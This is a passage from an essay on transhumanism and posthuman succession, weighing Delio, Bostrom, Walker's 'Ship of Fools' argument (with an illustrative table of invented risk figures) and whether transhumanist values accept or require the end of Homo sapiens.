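Some religious thinkers welcome the posthuman. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, follows the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who thought that evolution was moving towards unity in God. *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Carolina Sanz de la Fuente* (Peters and Sanz de la Fuente, 2026) discusses her view as part of a debate over whether society should support AI even for generating a posthuman species. Peters quotes Delio's description of Teilhard's "ultrahuman" as "not a cleverer species but a deeper one", with more love, justice and care for the whole.

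The ethicist Carolina Sanz de la Fuente argues for the motion. Like Delio, she thinks the Pope relies on an outdated picture in which humans stand above the rest of nature, and she blames that picture for much of the environmental crisis. Her support is cautious because she thinks our basic problems come from a lack of empathy and love, which neither superintelligence nor a new species would cure by itself.

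Peters answers that Delio's ultrahuman ought to comfort the Pope because it would preserve human dignity. Delio shows that a person can hope for a successor to humans without putting intelligence first. But the ultrahuman, even if deeper than we are, would still be a different species. If everyone became ultrahuman, the result would be pseudoextinction. If only some people did, Delio's hope for more love gives some idea of how ultrahumans might treat the remaining humans, but not of how long those humans would survive.

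Peters is more suspicious of Bostrom, who distinguishes dignity as excellence, which some people have more of than others, from dignity as the basic worth that every person has equally. Peters thinks Bostrom rejects equal worth in favour of excellence, and he fears a hierarchy in which beings with different qualities compete for dominance.

The passage Peters relies on doesn't support this. In it, Bostrom asks whether "Dignity as a Quality" would still have a role in a technological utopia. That question is about excellence and doesn't affect equal worth. In an earlier paper, *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), Bostrom argued that posthumans could have dignity without humans losing any. Western societies had already extended full moral status to women, people without property and people who were not white, without taking it from those who already had it.

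Equal worth, like Singer's equal consideration, gives superior beings no right to displace inferior ones. But dignity, like morphological freedom, belongs to individuals, so the last humans could all decide to have posthuman children without violating anyone's dignity. Objecting to that requires something like Jonas's principle or the commission's belief that humanity is a gift.

### The danger of staying human

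The philosopher Mark Walker answered critics who link transhumanism to extinction by arguing, in *Ship of Fools* (2009), that it is the best bet for preventing the extinction of civilisation. As technology improves, more people will be able to make weapons such as engineered viruses, and a single fanatic might be enough to destroy civilisation. Walker didn't think the world could give up the technology, so he concluded that creating beings wiser than ourselves, though dangerous, was less dangerous than leaving humans as they are with such weapons.

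To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that humanity, left as it is, has a 0.2 per cent chance of destroying itself each year. Suppose also that creating posthumans has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, but carries no further risk if it succeeds. Civilisation is then more likely to survive the first 111 years if humans stay as they are, but creating posthumans gives it a better chance of surviving for longer than that.

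Biological humans also need the posthumans to let them live, so their chance of surviving is 80 per cent multiplied by the chance that the posthumans would let them.

| Years ahead | Chance of survival if everyone stays human | Chance that civilisation survives with posthumans | How likely posthumans must be to keep humans for the gamble to help humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 80% | The gamble can't help |
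| 200 | 67% | 80% | 84% |
| 500 | 37% | 80% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 80% | 17% |

On these assumptions, a person who cares only about civilisation should take the gamble if she looks 200 years ahead. A person who cares about Homo sapiens should take it only if she is at least 84 per cent sure that posthumans would keep humans. Walker's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that refusing to create posthumans is automatically safe for our species, but it doesn't show that his own proposal is safe for us, because civilisation could survive without humans.

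The calculation also favors Walker's argument by treating the yearly risk as fixed, although governments could lower it by controlling dangerous materials, and by assuming that posthumans would be wise. If Peters is right that the fault lies in the will, greater intelligence might only make posthumans more capable of producing dangerous viruses. Walker recognized this problem and has also proposed selecting for genes linked to virtue, but nobody knows how to do that reliably.

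### Accepting, wanting and requiring

Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* strongly suggests that transhumanists accept succession. In a sentence Rubin quotes, Bostrom writes that "we may favor future people being posthuman rather than human" if the posthumans would have more worthwhile lives. The FAQ similarly says that the value of being human comes from having the raw material for being humane, such as compassion, humour, curiosity and the wish to be a better person. A posthuman could have all of these.

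If the FAQ is right, a future with humane posthumans and no humans need not have lost anything important. Rubin doubts that it is. He thinks compassion is good because we are separate beings who can suffer, and that we can't assume it would mean anything to beings who were not separate or could not suffer. But the critics are largely correct that Bostrom and the FAQ place little or no value on the survival of Homo sapiens for its own sake.

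Accepting human extinction is different from wanting it. The difference would show in how people responded if a billion contented humans could be added to a posthuman future without making anyone else worse off. Supporters of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, who want people to stop having children for the sake of other living things, would presumably regard those humans as a failure. Bostrom would have good reason to welcome them, because their lives would be worth living. Even Shiller would have no reason to object, since they would not be using resources needed for better lives.

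Transhumanists who see no special value in the human species have good reasons to protect every living human, but hardly any reason to care whether another generation of biological humans is born. They resemble a Roman who foresaw that Latin would turn into Italian, French and Spanish and didn't mind. He didn't want anyone silenced, but he had less reason than his neighbours to make his children learn the old grammar. If biological humans became rare, transhumanists who thought this way would respect those humans' choices but would probably not go to much trouble to encourage more births.

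Some transhumanist values could require the end of the human species. Under Savulescu's principle, parents should choose the child with the best prospects. If posthuman children always had better prospects, any couple who could have a posthuman child would be obliged not to have a human one. If everyone followed the principle, no more humans would be born. The FAQ's milder duty, to make a child as healthy as possible, could have the same result if health came to require a body that was no longer human.

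Transhumanists can avoid this result by saying that choosing an enhanced child is admirable but optional. They would then have to accept that having an ordinary human child is morally acceptable as well as legal, even when a couple could have had a posthuman one. Yudkowsky, at least, has publicly wondered whether that would be morally acceptable.
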